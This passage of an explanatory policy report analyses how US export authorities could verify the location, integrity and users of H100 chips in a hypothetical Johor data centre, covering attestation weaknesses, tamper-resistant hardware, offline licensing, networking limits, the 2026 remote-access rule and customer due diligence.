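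In August 2026, AMD disclosed a flaw that could let someone with physical access run their own code on its security processor, which AMD's threat model treats as fully trusted. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* (2026) also puts this attack outside the threat model, but this time AMD fixed the flaw anyway. It had released new firmware for its server processors in November and December 2025. AMD may have fixed this flaw because it was in firmware, which the company could change.

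Intel has taken another approach, identifying who controls a machine. Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney (2026), in *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)*, propose a signed statement that a particular Intel machine belongs to a named owner. A bank could then check that its server belonged to a cloud company whose physical security it trusted, and reject a report signed with a key from a machine in a private laboratory. According to Benny_Intel, in *Platform Ownership Endorsements*, Intel has released the first version of a tool that extracts the machine identities used in these statements.

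An ownership statement would help BIS less, because the owner in Johor is the one under suspicion. It could tie a licensed company to particular servers, which would be useful evidence if one of them turned up in Shenzhen, but it would not show that the company had not tampered with the hardware.

### Four failures that look alike

If the Johor operator cheats, BIS may receive a fresh nonce, a valid signature and the right hashes in each of these cases:

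| Failure | What answers BIS | Can revocation repair it? | Can an update repair it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extracted key | Any computer with a copy of the key | Yes, if BIS knows which key leaked, but the real chip then fails too | Not if the copied key is the permanent one |
| Genuine chip answering for another machine | A real H100 somewhere else | No, because the key is sound | Partly, by adding a better timing protocol |
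| Altered or counterfeit chip | A device with an accepted key and circuits that Nvidia did not design | Yes, for each chip BIS identifies | No |
| Flawed but correctly signed firmware | A real H100 running a release with a security hole | Yes, by rejecting the flawed version | Usually |

Recovering from key extraction is hard on the H100 because its identity key, which signs the certificate for its attestation key, is permanent. If only the attestation key had leaked, Nvidia could release a firmware update that gave the GPU a new one, and have verifiers reject the old certificate. But someone who had copied the identity key could sign a certificate for a new attestation key after every update. Nvidia would have to revoke the chip's identity, and the chip could never pass attestation again.

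Revocation also requires somebody to notice the leak. If the chip and the copy both answered challenges, BIS might see the same identity in two places. But a careful smuggler would keep the real chip offline and let only the copy reply. Verifiers also need an up-to-date revocation list, which Nertney warns they may not have when working offline.

A leak that affected every H100 would be worse. Nvidia would have to either revoke the whole model, which would cut off honest owners too, or leave BIS unable to rely on any H100's report. Intel's processors are more flexible because they allow a factory reset, which the 2026 essay describes as giving a machine a new identity and invalidating old ownership statements. But an owner who had extracted the first key could probably extract the next.

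An operator can have a genuine chip answer for another machine by forwarding the challenge to it, without extracting a key or altering anything. Timing can rule out a relay from as far away as Shenzhen, but a relay between two buildings in Johor might add less than a tenth of a millisecond. Each identity still needs a real H100, so forwarding can hide where chips are but cannot increase their number.

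A counterfeit chip fails attestation unless it has an extracted key or a false certificate. Altering a genuine chip is harder, because it requires changing the circuits in the factory or modifying finished silicon without breaking it. An owner who only wanted to hide a diversion would probably copy a key or forward the challenges instead.

Flawed firmware is the easiest of the four to repair. The maker fixes the flaw and signs a new release, and verifiers stop accepting the old one. Intel's *Platform Security Guidance* lists the action needed for each disclosed flaw, and relying parties can use attestation to check that a machine has the update. This works only if BIS requires the new version, since a dishonest owner has no other reason to install it.

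If an owner used a firmware flaw to copy a chip's permanent key, a later firmware update would fix the flaw, but the owner would still have the key. If the flaw were in the first program the chip runs, which is stored in read-only memory, Nvidia could not replace that program on chips it had already sold.

### Evidence that does not depend on the key

BIS would need evidence from outside the chip to tell these cases apart. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* argues that more access can often make up for missing technology, and that inspections could begin immediately if governments allowed them. Disconnecting a server from the network during an inspection guards against it forwarding challenges to a chip elsewhere, but a small computer hidden in a replica would still sign correctly if it held a copied key.

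A demanding calculation would expose that computer. The AI Diffusion Framework's cap works out at about 15,800 TPP per H100. TPP counts operations in trillions per second, so with 16-bit numbers the chip can do

15,800 / 16 ≈ 990 trillion operations per second

If the hidden computer can do 10 trillion operations per second, a calculation that keeps an H100 busy for 10 minutes would take it about 16 hours. Even a cheaper GPU with a third of the H100's speed would need half an hour. The inspector would have to choose the problem on the spot and have a way to check the answer. The operator could still move one real H100 from server to server, so the inspector would need to test many servers at once or seal each one after its test.

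This shows that a server contains a powerful chip, but not that Nvidia's design is intact. To check the design, a laboratory could take a sample chip, remove its packaging, strip it layer by layer, photograph each layer with an electron microscope, and compare the pictures with confidential design files from Nvidia. This would destroy the chip, and it would be a very large job because the H100 has about 80 billion transistors.

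How much a sample can reveal depends on where somebody made the change. If they altered the masks, the patterns from which TSMC prints the circuits, every chip printed from those masks would have the alteration, and examining one chip could reveal it. If they modified 100 of the 1,000 Johor chips individually, a random sample of 10 would miss all of them about 35 percent of the time. Imaging might also find nothing wrong with a chip whose key had leaked, since its circuits could still match Nvidia's design.

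Inspecting a chip without destroying it is less precise. Silicon is transparent to some infrared light, so a microscope can see circuits through the back of a chip. But the light's wavelength is around 1,000 nanometres and the smallest structures on an H100 measure tens of nanometres, so the image can show large blocks but not individual transistors. It might reveal a crude counterfeit but would probably miss a small, deliberate change.

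Supply-chain records can reveal other problems. TSMC's count of working chips should equal Nvidia's count of chips certified, scrapped and in stock. If TSMC made 100,000 working chips and Nvidia issued 100,400 certificates, the extra 400 would need an explanation. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* considers the chip supply chain narrow enough to monitor, and proposes that inspectors locate chips at a known starting point, such as the factory, and keep them under observation from then on.

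Such records are only as reliable as the people and systems that make them. They can show that chip 417 left the factory in good order, but not what its owner did later. Nobody can recreate an unbroken custody record for H100s already in Johor. An inspection could start a new record now, but BIS would have to accept the uncertainty about the earlier months.

### Using the silicon as a fingerprint

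A physically unclonable function is a circuit whose output depends on tiny, accidental differences between chips. Two chips with the same design produce different outputs from the same input, and even the manufacturer cannot choose those outputs.

The answers are slightly noisy, so a verifier looks for a close match. Suppose the factory records a 128-bit answer before sale. The same chip's next answer might differ in about 6 bits because of temperature or electrical noise. Each bit of a different chip's answer would match only by chance, so about 64 would differ. A verifier that accepted up to 25 differences would almost never confuse the two chips.

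A chip can also use the circuit to generate its secret key each time it starts, so that no permanent copy is stored in fuses. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* describes a research programme to build a signing device this way, on the principle that probing tends to destroy the variations that produce the key. The work will take about four years. The approach helps most when the chip is off, because the key has to exist somewhere inside the chip while it is signing.

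The argument about messages also partly applies to this circuit, because an attacker who recorded enough of its answers, or learned to predict them, could imitate it on a computer. It is too late to add such a circuit to the Johor H100s. Tee and Happel's fingerprinting program runs on existing GPUs, but their trial does not show how well it would work against an owner who had months to study the GPU.

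### Attacks that are possible but expensive

A security system can be useful even if a skilled attacker can defeat it. IAPS accepts that moderately and highly advanced opponents could manipulate location checks, but argues that adding a central chip registry would make deception at scale harder, more expensive, and probably impractical for most opponents other than states. Smugglers would then need a hardware laboratory as well as the shell company and new labels they need now.

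How much this deters depends on whether the attacker pays once or for every chip. Let *F* be the cost of developing an attack, *c* the cost of applying it to one chip, *n* the number of chips and *g* the profit from smuggling one. Leaving aside the risk of punishment, the attack is worthwhile if

*F* / *n* + *c* < *g*

Suppose, using invented figures, that developing the attack costs $5 million, applying it costs $1,000 per chip, and each smuggled chip brings a profit of $10,000 before these costs. The attack would cost $51,000 per chip for 100 chips, so it would lose money. It would cost $6,000 per chip for the 1,000 chips in Johor and $1,500 per chip for 10,000 chips, so it would be profitable in both cases. If applying the attack cost $12,000 per chip, it would lose money at any scale.

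A high development cost therefore deters small dealers more than large rings like the one alleged in the Super Micro case. A group that had developed the attack could also sell it as a service, so its customers would not have to pay to develop it themselves. A state that wanted the chips for military research might pay far more than their market price. The IAPS argument is strongest when every chip needs slow, skilled work that risks damaging it, which is one reason to put chips in tamper-resistant enclosures. Nobody has published a reliable figure for what such work would cost on an H100.

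Occasional visits can make cheating harder still. Copied keys might let one computer in Johor answer for all 1,000 chips, but an inspector would find no H100s in the racks, and the smuggler could not pass the calculation test without buying similar chips. If BIS visited a random 5 percent of sites each year, the site would still have about an 86 percent chance of going three years without a visit. At 20 percent a year, the chance would fall to about half.

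## What could be added to the hardware?

The Johor H100s have permanent keys and no casing that reacts when someone opens it, so BIS has to rely on inspections to discover tampering. Researchers have proposed several additions for later chips, and a few would also work on chips already in use. Some additions would make a chip's evidence harder to forge, and others would limit what a diverted chip can do.

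### Open designs for the security module

A security module is a small processor, on the AI chip or beside it, that holds the secret keys and signs the reports. The H100 has its own security processors, but their firmware is mostly closed. OpenTitan and Caliptra are published designs for the same job. Both are roots of trust in silicon, and chipmakers can build Caliptra into data-centre chips. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) lists both as alternatives to closed processors such as Intel's Management Engine.

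With an open design, BIS, the Malaysian government or a rival chipmaker could check the circuits for flaws or back doors. That would make claims about a chip's identity and firmware more reliable, but everyone would still have to trust the factory to follow the design. Petrie and Aarne suggest scanning randomly chosen chips to compare them with the design, and using three processors from different manufacturers so that any two can outvote the third. If each processor had an independent 5 percent chance of containing a back door, the chance that two or more had one would be about 0.7 percent.

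Chipmakers have commercial reasons to be slow to improve security. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) points out that if the same chip runs AI and verifies what it runs, tighter security can mean delaying or replacing the whole chip. Hardware-security academics interviewed for that study said chip companies rarely ask leading research laboratories to attack their products. The study therefore considers putting verification on separate hardware.

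### Seals and enclosures

A tamper-evident enclosure shows an inspector that someone has opened it. A tamper-responding enclosure also reacts to being opened, for example by erasing the chip's keys. Either would help prevent or detect key copying, because an owner would have to get through the enclosure before probing the chip.

One kind of responding enclosure has a fine conductor running back and forth through its walls. A sensor measures the conductor's electrical properties, which change if someone drills through the conductor. A battery keeps the sensor working while the server is off. Another kind derives the key from the electrical properties of the wall itself, much as a physically unclonable function derives one from silicon. If someone damages the wall, the chip can no longer reconstruct the key. This kind needs no battery, but deriving the key can take seconds, so Petrie and Aarne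 would add a faster sensor.

Erasing the key is enough for a location check, because the chip can no longer sign. Disabling the chip itself takes something more destructive. Petrie and Aarne's options include a charged capacitor that burns out critical circuits and a thin layer of nanothermite, a material that gives off intense heat when ignited.

Some commercial devices already have such protection. Petrie and Aarne count four, from IBM and Private Machines, with the top rating under FIPS 140, the US government's standard for cryptographic hardware. Nobody has publicly broken these four, though researchers broke an older IBM model. Petrie and Aarne think states can probably defeat even the best enclosures, but find it hard to estimate what each attack would cost.

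AI chips are harder to enclose than cryptographic devices because they produce much more heat, up to 1,200 watts for an Nvidia B200. Air or coolant has to pass through the enclosure's wall without giving an attacker a way in. Repairs are also a problem, because each one gives a dishonest owner an excuse to break a seal. At the failure rate recorded at the US supercomputing centre, staff in Johor would have to open four or five sealed servers a year. A sealed rack of 72 GPUs would have about a 28 percent chance of needing a repair within a year.

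False alarms matter more if the response to tampering is destructive. At one false alarm per 1,000 chips a year, Johor would lose one chip a year and a cluster of 100,000 would lose 100. Tamper-evident seals avoid this because an inspector decides what a broken seal means. But inspectors have to visit, and attackers reportedly defeated some Cold War seals.

### A second processor that checks rules

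Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEG, combine an enclosure with a second processor. The *flex HEGs memo* (2024), published on computer scientist Yoshua Bengio's website, described a secure processor in a securely assembled chassis that would determine whether a chip complied with rules. Petrie and Aarne developed the technical options in a report for ARIA, a British research funding agency.

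In the main design, the second processor, called the guarantee processor, sits between the AI chip and the outside world, with both inside the enclosure. It works as follows:

1. The parties agree on a rule, such as a maximum number of linked chips, and write a program to check it.
2. A required number of them sign the program. The guarantee processor accepts it only if it has enough valid signatures.
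3. The guarantee processor examines the data and instructions going to and from the AI chip, and may also read parts of its memory.
4. If the chip has kept to the rule, the guarantee processor signs a certificate confirming this. The certificate need not reveal the customer's model or data.
5. If the parties have agreed to enforcement, the guarantee processor can also block work that breaks the rule.

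Petrie and Aarne explain how such processors could count the operations behind a training run. Suppose chip A does 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which does 1,000 more and sends it back. If each chip passed on only a running total, A would add its own 2,000 to the 3,000 it received from B and get 5,000, counting its own work twice. To avoid this, each guarantee processor keeps a separate entry for every chip that contributed, so the total is 3,000. An entry takes about 28 bytes, so the log for all 1,000 Johor chips would be about 28 kilobytes.

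An owner could still try to disguise the results of an earlier run as fresh data. Petrie and Aarne would require either that an auditor inspect incoming data or that the system delay it, which could slow legitimate work. Even an accurate count would show only how much computing someone did, but not its purpose.

The traffic between chips also has to be encrypted. An H100 can exchange 900 billion bytes a second with its neighbours, and Petrie and Aarne estimate that encryption takes about 75 operations per byte. The chip can do 1.98 × 10¹⁵ simple operations a second, so the share of its computing power needed is

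900 × 10⁹ × 75 / (1.98 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 3 percent

Dedicated circuits might reduce this. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, considers the overhead of passing all traffic through a guarantee processor an open engineering question. Petrie and Aarne mention an existing prototype, but it measures the chip's power use in detail, which is much less than reading the chip's data or controlling its work.

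### Offline licensing in Johor

With offline licensing, a chip needs a regularly renewed digital operating licence to keep working at full speed. This is separate from the export licence that BIS grants to the seller. The chip checks the operating licence itself, without an internet connection, so staff can deliver new licences on a memory stick.

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* divides the system into a licence, a meter and a throttle. The meter could count clock cycles, which are easy to track and roughly reflect how much computing the chip has done. At 1.5 billion cycles a second, 30 days of continuous work is about 3.9 × 10¹⁵ cycles. A monthly renewal for chip 417 could then go like this:

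1. The chip generates a random number. The operator sends it, with the chip's identity, to a licensing authority.
2. The authority checks BIS's conditions, for instance that the chip recently gave a fast reply to the Singapore landmark.
3. If the chip meets the conditions, the authority signs a licence containing the random number, the chip's identity and an allowance of 3.9 × 10¹⁵ cycles.
4. The chip checks the signature using the authority's public key, which the manufacturer has built into its circuits. It also checks that the number and identity match its own.
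5. The chip adds the allowance to its meter, which counts down as it works.
6. The operator requests another licence before the meter reaches zero.

Here the chip chooses the random number, rather than the verifier as in attestation, so that the chip can check that the licence is new. Without this check, the operator could load the same licence every month. Including the chip's identity prevents the operator from using one licence for all 1,000 chips.

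The chip also needs only the authority's public key to check a licence, so it doesn't have to store a secret. To run the chip without permission, an attacker has to steal the authority's secret key or alter the chip's meter, throttle or licence-checking circuits.

### A missed renewal

Designs differ in what happens at zero. In a RAND scheme that Ansari describes, a GPU falls to 1 percent of its normal performance. If every Johor chip missed its renewal, the site would have the computing power of about 10 H100s. If only chip 417 missed it, a job using that chip could still run about 100 times slower until staff removed the chip, because many AI jobs divide the work evenly among chips and wait for the slowest.

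Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes that the chip stop entirely. In his design, the allowance also resets to zero whenever the power goes off. Smugglers who unplugged the Johor servers and shipped them to Shenzhen would therefore need new licences to use the chips. But after a power cut in Johor, an honest operator would also have to get 1,000 new licences before restarting work. Storing the allowance in permanent memory would solve that problem, but smugglers could then use whatever remained, up to a month's worth.

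With licensing, a diverted chip can stop working even if BIS never finds it. That should lower what buyers will pay for smuggled chips, leaving less profit to pay for an attack.

However, licensing cannot show where the chips are. Smugglers in Shenzhen could send each chip's random number to an accomplice in Johor, who would request the licence as usual, so the authority needs a separate location check or inspection before it signs. If the smugglers also have a copy of chip 417's attestation key, a computer in Johor can pass the location check, and the authority will license the chip even though it is in Shenzhen.

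Short licences leave smugglers less time but make any interruption more serious for honest operators. Petrie suggests making licences valid for days, to allow time to deliver new ones by satellite or on a storage device if the normal connection fails. Unused allowance could also build up on idle chips if the meter counts cycles rather than dates. Petrie and Aarne suggest requiring usage reports to discourage this.

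### Thousands of small off-switches

If a chip has only one meter and one throttle, an attacker may need to defeat only one of them. Petrie proposes instead to put thousands of independent security blocks in each chip. Each block would generate its own random number, check its own licence and control a small but necessary operation, such as routing data left or right. An attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits they control.

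A block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use fewer than 400 million, or less than 0.5 percent of the H100's 80 billion. Petrie designed the system mainly to stop a secret billion-dollar project from unlocking more than 10,000 chips. Editing thousands of tiny circuits on each chip would be very slow, so the cost per chip should stay high even after the attackers developed a method.

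If all the blocks share a flaw, however, a single attack might defeat them all. To reduce this risk, Petrie would mix several designs, including some that use different cryptography or none. A faulty block could also stop an honest owner's chip from working. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), which proposes offline licensing as a way for governments to pause AI development, describes tamper-protected hardware as more robust than firmware but slower to develop and deploy.

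### Limiting how many chips work together

Training a large AI model takes many chips that exchange data quickly. In a "fixed set", chips could communicate at full speed only with an approved group and much more slowly with all others. Ansari describes a proposal that began with a BIS request for comment and would limit communication outside the approved group to less than 1 gigabyte a second. An adjustable cap would instead limit the number of partners a chip can have, and a regulator could change the limit later.

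As a simplified example, suppose a model has 70 billion parameters and each training update takes two bytes per parameter, or 140 gigabytes. Sending one update takes about 0.16 seconds at the H100's 900 gigabytes a second, but 140 seconds under a limit of 1 gigabyte a second. A chatbot's written answer is a few kilobytes, so the limit would hardly affect a group of chips serving customers. The limit would also make a few stolen chips less useful, because a smuggler could not easily combine them with chips from elsewhere.

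But training methods can work around the limit. If the groups exchanged updates once every 500 steps instead of at every step, the 140 seconds would add only 0.28 seconds per step. Ansari reports that startups have already trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents at ordinary internet speeds. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* also warns of an attack that requires tampering with only a few chips, which then act as bridges and pass combined updates between groups.

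Networking limits don't show where a chip is or who uses it. They also make repairs harder, because a regulator has to approve each replacement chip and prevent the owner from using repairs to enlarge the group of connected chips.

### Chips already sold

Nobody can add security blocks to the circuits of the Johor H100s, but Nvidia could write new firmware that requires an operating licence. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* considers this possible but very unlikely to withstand an attack by a state. One known attack on similar devices replaces the firmware and disturbs the chip's voltage at the exact moment the chip checks the signature. A smuggler might also keep the old firmware, even if BIS made the update a condition of the export licence.

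Another option is to retrofit a guarantee processor. Petrie and Aarne prefer to put it on the network card, which operators can replace without replacing the GPU. A modified card could observe and encrypt the traffic between the 125 servers, but the eight GPUs inside each server exchange data without using the card. The card could try to read the GPUs' memory, but Nvidia's confidential computing mode currently blocks other companies' devices from doing so. An owner could disconnect an added device more easily than one built into the chip, so it would need a seal or an enclosure.

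Cameras, seals and limits in the network switches would require even fewer changes. Installing any of these requires physical access to the chips, so none would help with chips already hidden in China. Those chips would remain unrestricted until they broke or became too old to be worth running.

### How long it would take

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives feasibility ratings and development times from November 2024, and Ansari rated similar ideas in April 2026. On Ansari's scale, "near-term" ideas need engineering but no fundamental research, ideas that "require R&D" lack working prototypes, and "speculative" ideas have no clear way to build them.

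| Addition | *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* | Ansari | Possible on chips already sold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tamper-evident protection | High, 1–5 years | Not rated separately | Yes, in some forms |
| Tamper-proof enclosure | Medium, 1–5 years | Not rated separately | Yes, in some forms |
| FlexHEG | Medium, 2–5 years | Requires R&D | Yes, as an add-on |
| Operating licences in firmware | Medium, 1–3 years | Near-term if built on existing security features | Yes |
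| Off-switches built into the chip | Not rated separately | Requires R&D | No |
| Fixed sets built into the chip | Medium, 3–5 years | Speculative | No |
| Limits in networking equipment | High, 1–2 years | Near-term | Yes |

The most specific retrofit estimate is for a location-checking add-on with a secure processor and a tamper-proof enclosure. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that it would take perhaps one to two years to develop, and another year to mass-produce and fit to existing chips. If work had started when that estimate appeared, the devices would have been in place between late 2026 and late 2027. Ansari's rating suggests that the full FlexHEG design was still far from deployment in April 2026.

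Petrie and Aarne outline a $10 million to $100 million project for a version based on the network card. Their estimates for its parts total roughly 40 to 90 person-years, excluding the work of combining the parts and testing the result. They expected deployment within two to four years if the device proved easy to integrate. For hardware built into the AI chip, they estimated one to four years to change the designs and another 2.7 to 3.9 years for the new chips to replace the old ones, or 3.7 to 7.9 years in total. An earlier CNAS estimate, which Ansari cites, comes to 5.5 to 8 years. The two estimates are not fully independent, because Onni Aarne worked on both.

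The device's cost per chip is less clear. Petrie and Aarne guess that AI developers would accept a cost increase of 1 to 2 percent in typical cases and 5 percent if regulations required it. An H100 costs about $25,000, so 1 to 2 percent would be $250 to $500. That range is a target for the designers, not an estimate of what the device would cost.

Chipmakers may need an incentive to pay for security features. In *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, Burga proposes looser export limits for chips with approved features. He designed the proposal for the January 2025 rules, which let a company in a middle-tier country import the equivalent of 1,700 H100s a year without a licence. He would have cut this limit to 200 for a list of countries that includes Malaysia, but kept it at 1,700 for certified chips. The Johor buyer would then have needed a licence to import all 1,000 chips unless they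 were certified. Burga opposes requiring every feature at once, because some are not yet commercially viable. He also advises against relying on any of them in China or Russia, where the state might defeat them.

### A new target for attackers

A system that can stop a smuggled chip from working can also stop a legitimate one. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* warns that an agency with this power would attract attackers even if it never misused the power. The report also describes the Clipper chip of the 1990s, which the US National Security Agency designed so that government agencies could listen to encrypted calls. The chip was never widely used, partly because of privacy concerns and technical weaknesses.

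Petrie warns that someone who steals a licensing authority's secret keys can issue unlimited licences, and someone who destroys every copy can stop all the chips permanently. He recommends backing up the keys in several places, using different keys for different batches of chips, and requiring several parties to sign each licence.

The signing rule has to balance the two dangers. If a licence needs signatures from *k* of *n* parties, then

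keys needed to forge a licence = *k*

parties an attacker must disable to block licences = *n* − *k* + 1

If three of five parties must sign each licence, an attacker needs three keys to forge a licence and must disable three parties to block one. Requiring all five signatures makes forgery harder, but an attacker could then stop the chips by disabling any one party.

The number of signatures required also matters when governments hold the keys. If the United States and Malaysia both had to sign, either could shut down the Johor data centre by refusing. If one signature were enough, Malaysia could keep the chips running even if the United States objected. Ansari considers this kind of political leverage, more than the technology, the main objection to disabling chips remotely, and notes that nobody has worked out in detail how governments would share the authority.

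Some designs limit the damage. In Petrie's design, nobody can send a chip an "off" command. The chip stops only when its allowance runs out or it loses power, so an attack on the authority would normally leave operators some time to respond. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) would keep the tamper response separate from the guarantee processor, so that nobody could trigger the response remotely. Petrie and Aarne also discuss guaranteeing a minimum level of performance that no later rule could take away. But if someone found a security flaw in that guaranteed version, the authorities could not fix it without the owners' cooperation.

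Reporting a location is much less dangerous than controlling whether a chip runs. If attackers took over the Singapore landmark, they could learn roughly where chips were, hide a diversion or make honest operators look suspicious. The reporting software could also have flaws. But the landmark could not stop the Johor chips, which would keep working while BIS investigated.

This difference disappears if operating licences are issued automatically and only after a fast reply. A broken landmark or a damaged cable between Johor and Singapore could then stop 1,000 legitimate chips once their allowances ran out. BIS could reduce that risk by having a person review each failed check before the authority refuses a licence, and by accepting an inspector's report in place of a fast reply.

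## Can anyone prove who is using the chips?

A chip can sit in its licensed building and pass every location check while a customer in another country uses it. US export rules mostly did not cover this until November 2026. BIS concluded in a January 2009 advisory opinion that its regulations did not apply to providing computing capacity over a network, and reaffirmed that view in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Chinese companies could generally rent H100s abroad even though they could not lawfully import them.

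BIS narrowed that freedom with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim final rule that took effect on 19 November. A new section of the regulations, 744.24, requires a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced chips when the party doing so has "knowledge" that they are for a data centre that will give covered customers a significant volume of computing power. Covered customers are companies that have their headquarters, or whose ultimate parent has its headquarters, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The data centre can be in any country, and the access can be direct or indirect. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems.

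The same rule requires a licence for most advanced-chip exports to Malaysia, so the Johor order needs one no matter who the customers are. The operator now also has to know who its customers are, and who owns them, for as long as it runs the chips.

### Where the threshold falls

A "significant" volume means more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP. The AI Diffusion Framework's import cap worked out at about 15,800 TPP per H100, which gives

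12,000,000 / 15,800 ≈ 759.5 chips

The chip's speed provides a check. An H100 can do about 1,980 trillion 8-bit operations a second. Multiplying 1,980 by 8 gives 15,840 TPP, which puts the threshold at 757.6 chips. The difference hardly matters in practice, because the Johor chips come eight to a server. On either figure, a customer with 94 servers is below the threshold and one with 95 is above it. (Both figures are for the H100 in eight-chip servers. The slower plug-in card has a lower TPP.)

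The 1,000 Johor chips have a combined TPP of about 15.8 million, so a single covered customer that used them all would exceed the threshold by nearly a third. A customer that used 500 would be well below the threshold.

When several covered customers use one site, it is less clear whether to add their computing power together. If two of them had 400 chips each, they would have 6.3 million TPP apiece and 12.6 million together. Wiley describes the threshold as applying to computing power for "an entity", but *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), from the law firm Morrison Foerster, refers to "companies", which suggests adding them up. Morrison Foerster considers the threshold and the method of aggregation worth raising in companies' comments to BIS, which are due by 19 January 2027.

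TPP also measures speed, not how much computing a customer does. A covered customer that used 700 chips for a year would stay under the threshold, although it would get about 255 times as much computing as one that used all 1,000 for a day.

The rule can still apply if an operator divides the chips between two buildings. According to Morrison Foerster, the threshold also covers "linked data centers", which share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Two sites with 500 chips each would count as 1,000 if the operator ran them that way. To check this, BIS would need to see how the operator configured its networks and scheduling software, which the chips' attestation reports do not record.

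### Duties that begin after the sale

Under the US export regulations, knowledge of a fact includes awareness that it is highly probable as well as certainty, and BIS can infer knowledge from a deliberate effort not to find out. Under section 744.24, only what a party knows at the time of its own transaction counts. If Nvidia's distributor sold the Johor chips in March for a weather-forecasting business, and the operator rented 800 of them to a Chinese company in September, the distributor might have had no reason to foresee the rental.

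The September deal would still need a licence. BIS requires the owner, the operator or whoever else makes the transfer to get one if a data centre begins to provide significant computing power to covered customers after the original export. Morrison Foerster adds that this applies even to someone who had no part in the original sale. The chips would not have moved, so the landmark in Singapore would get the same fast replies as before.

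Data centres that were already serving covered customers above the threshold have 90 days from the effective date, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence if they want to continue. Otherwise they "face future export restrictions". BIS will depend largely on the operators to identify themselves, because the chips' identities and locations would not show which data centres these are.

### What a credential can prove

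Cryptography can connect a job to a credential, meaning a key or signed document that someone uses to show who they are. Suppose a forecasting company in Singapore wants to rent 800 of the Johor chips:

1. The company opens an account, shows the operator its incorporation papers and registers a public key. It keeps the secret key in a hardware token, a small device that signs messages without revealing the key.
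2. To start a job, an employee uses the token to sign a request containing a new random number from the operator, a hash of the program and the number of chips.
3. The operator checks the signature and loads the program into protected virtual machines on 100 servers. Software in each virtual machine puts a hash of the request into the processor's attestation report, which ties the program to the company's key.
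4. The operator's scheduling software records the key, the chips and the start and finish times, and signs the record.
5. The company pays from a bank account in its own name.

If all this works, BIS can establish that someone who could use the token requested this program on these chips, and that the money came from the company's account. The company would struggle to deny later that its token signed the request. But the link between the key and the company still depends on the papers in the first step. A dishonest operator could generate a key itself, attach it to an invented customer and produce equally valid signatures.

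A real company's key doesn't reveal who owns the company either. A holding company in the British Virgin Islands might own 60 percent of the forecasting company, and a company in Shenzhen might own 70 percent of the holding company. The Shenzhen company's indirect stake would be only 42 percent, but it could probably control both companies because there is a majority stake at each level. The beneficial owner, the person who ultimately owns or controls a company, might also be someone else, through a loan agreement or a nominee who holds shares for them. The token would produce the same signature in all these cases, and it would keep working if the company were sold.

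The forecasting company could also be a reseller. It could sign every request with its own key, run other people's programs and pass on the results. The operator's records would still show one customer in Singapore. The operator could require each of the reseller's clients to sign too, but the reseller could make up keys for them.

Resellers can also hide the size of a customer. If a Chinese company rented 300 Johor chips through each of three resellers, each reseller would see a client with 4.7 million TPP. Together the 900 chips come to 14.2 million, above the threshold. To notice this, someone would have to combine the three resellers' records and recognise the company, which might have used a different name with each.

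Lending a credential is even simpler. The employee in Singapore could sign requests written by someone in Shenzhen, or leave the token plugged into a computer which that person controls remotely. Timing the token's replies would correctly place the token in Singapore. A face scan would identify the employee who logged in, but not the person who wrote the program or received the finished model. Login security works well against thieves because the account holder wants to keep them out, but here the account holder is helping the person in Shenzhen.

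### Checking customers

Linking a key to the people who use it mostly takes investigation. BIS requires "robust due diligence" from data centres and chip exporters, which must find out whether anyone in the listed countries owns or controls a customer, even through other companies. A January 2026 rule on licences for chip sales to China, in the Federal Register (2026), requires the final recipient to use rigorous "know your customer" procedures to keep unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely.

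In Johor, a customer check would start with company registers, the directors' identity documents, an ownership chart and government lists of restricted companies. Most of this evidence depends on the accuracy of what the customer or a foreign register supplies. The customer's finances may reveal more. At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, 800 chips cost about $14 million a year. If a two-year-old forecasting company has annual sales of $1 million, the operator should ask who is paying.

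An auditor can then check whether the operator did this work properly. If the operator had 40 customers, one of them a front for a Chinese company, a random sample of 10 files would include the front only a quarter of the time. At a site with 1,000 chips, no more than one customer can exceed the threshold of 758 at once, so rather than sampling at random, the auditor should begin with the largest customer and then look for shared owners, addresses or bank accounts among the others. A carefully forged file could still pass, and an auditor paid by the operator has some reason not to look too hard.

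The auditor can compare signed usage logs with the files. To make a log hard to rewrite, the software puts a hash of each entry into the next one, so changing one entry would change every later hash. The operator could still rewrite the whole log from that entry onwards, so the software should send the latest hash to BIS or the auditor each day. A rewritten log would then not match the hashes already sent.

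This protects entries after the software has written them, but it does not make them true or complete. The operator could rent out some chips without logging the job. One check is to have the log assign each of the Johor site's 24,000 daily chip-hours to a customer, maintenance or idle time. If 300 chips logged as idle were running at their full 700 watts, they would use about 5,000 kilowatt-hours a day, which should be visible on the electricity meter. The meter would show that the chips were in use, but not who was using them.

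| Evidence | What it can establish | What it relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Login or signed request | Somebody used a registered key | The key's holder not lending it |
| Payment record | Which account the money came from | The bank's checks on the account holder |
| Customer check | What documents and registers showed about ownership on one date | Honest documents and accurate registers |
| Audit | Whether the operator followed its procedures in the files the auditor saw | An independent auditor and a full list of customers |
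| Signed usage log | Which key had which chips, and when | Logging software that covers every job, on hardware nobody has tampered with |

### The Megaspeed investigations

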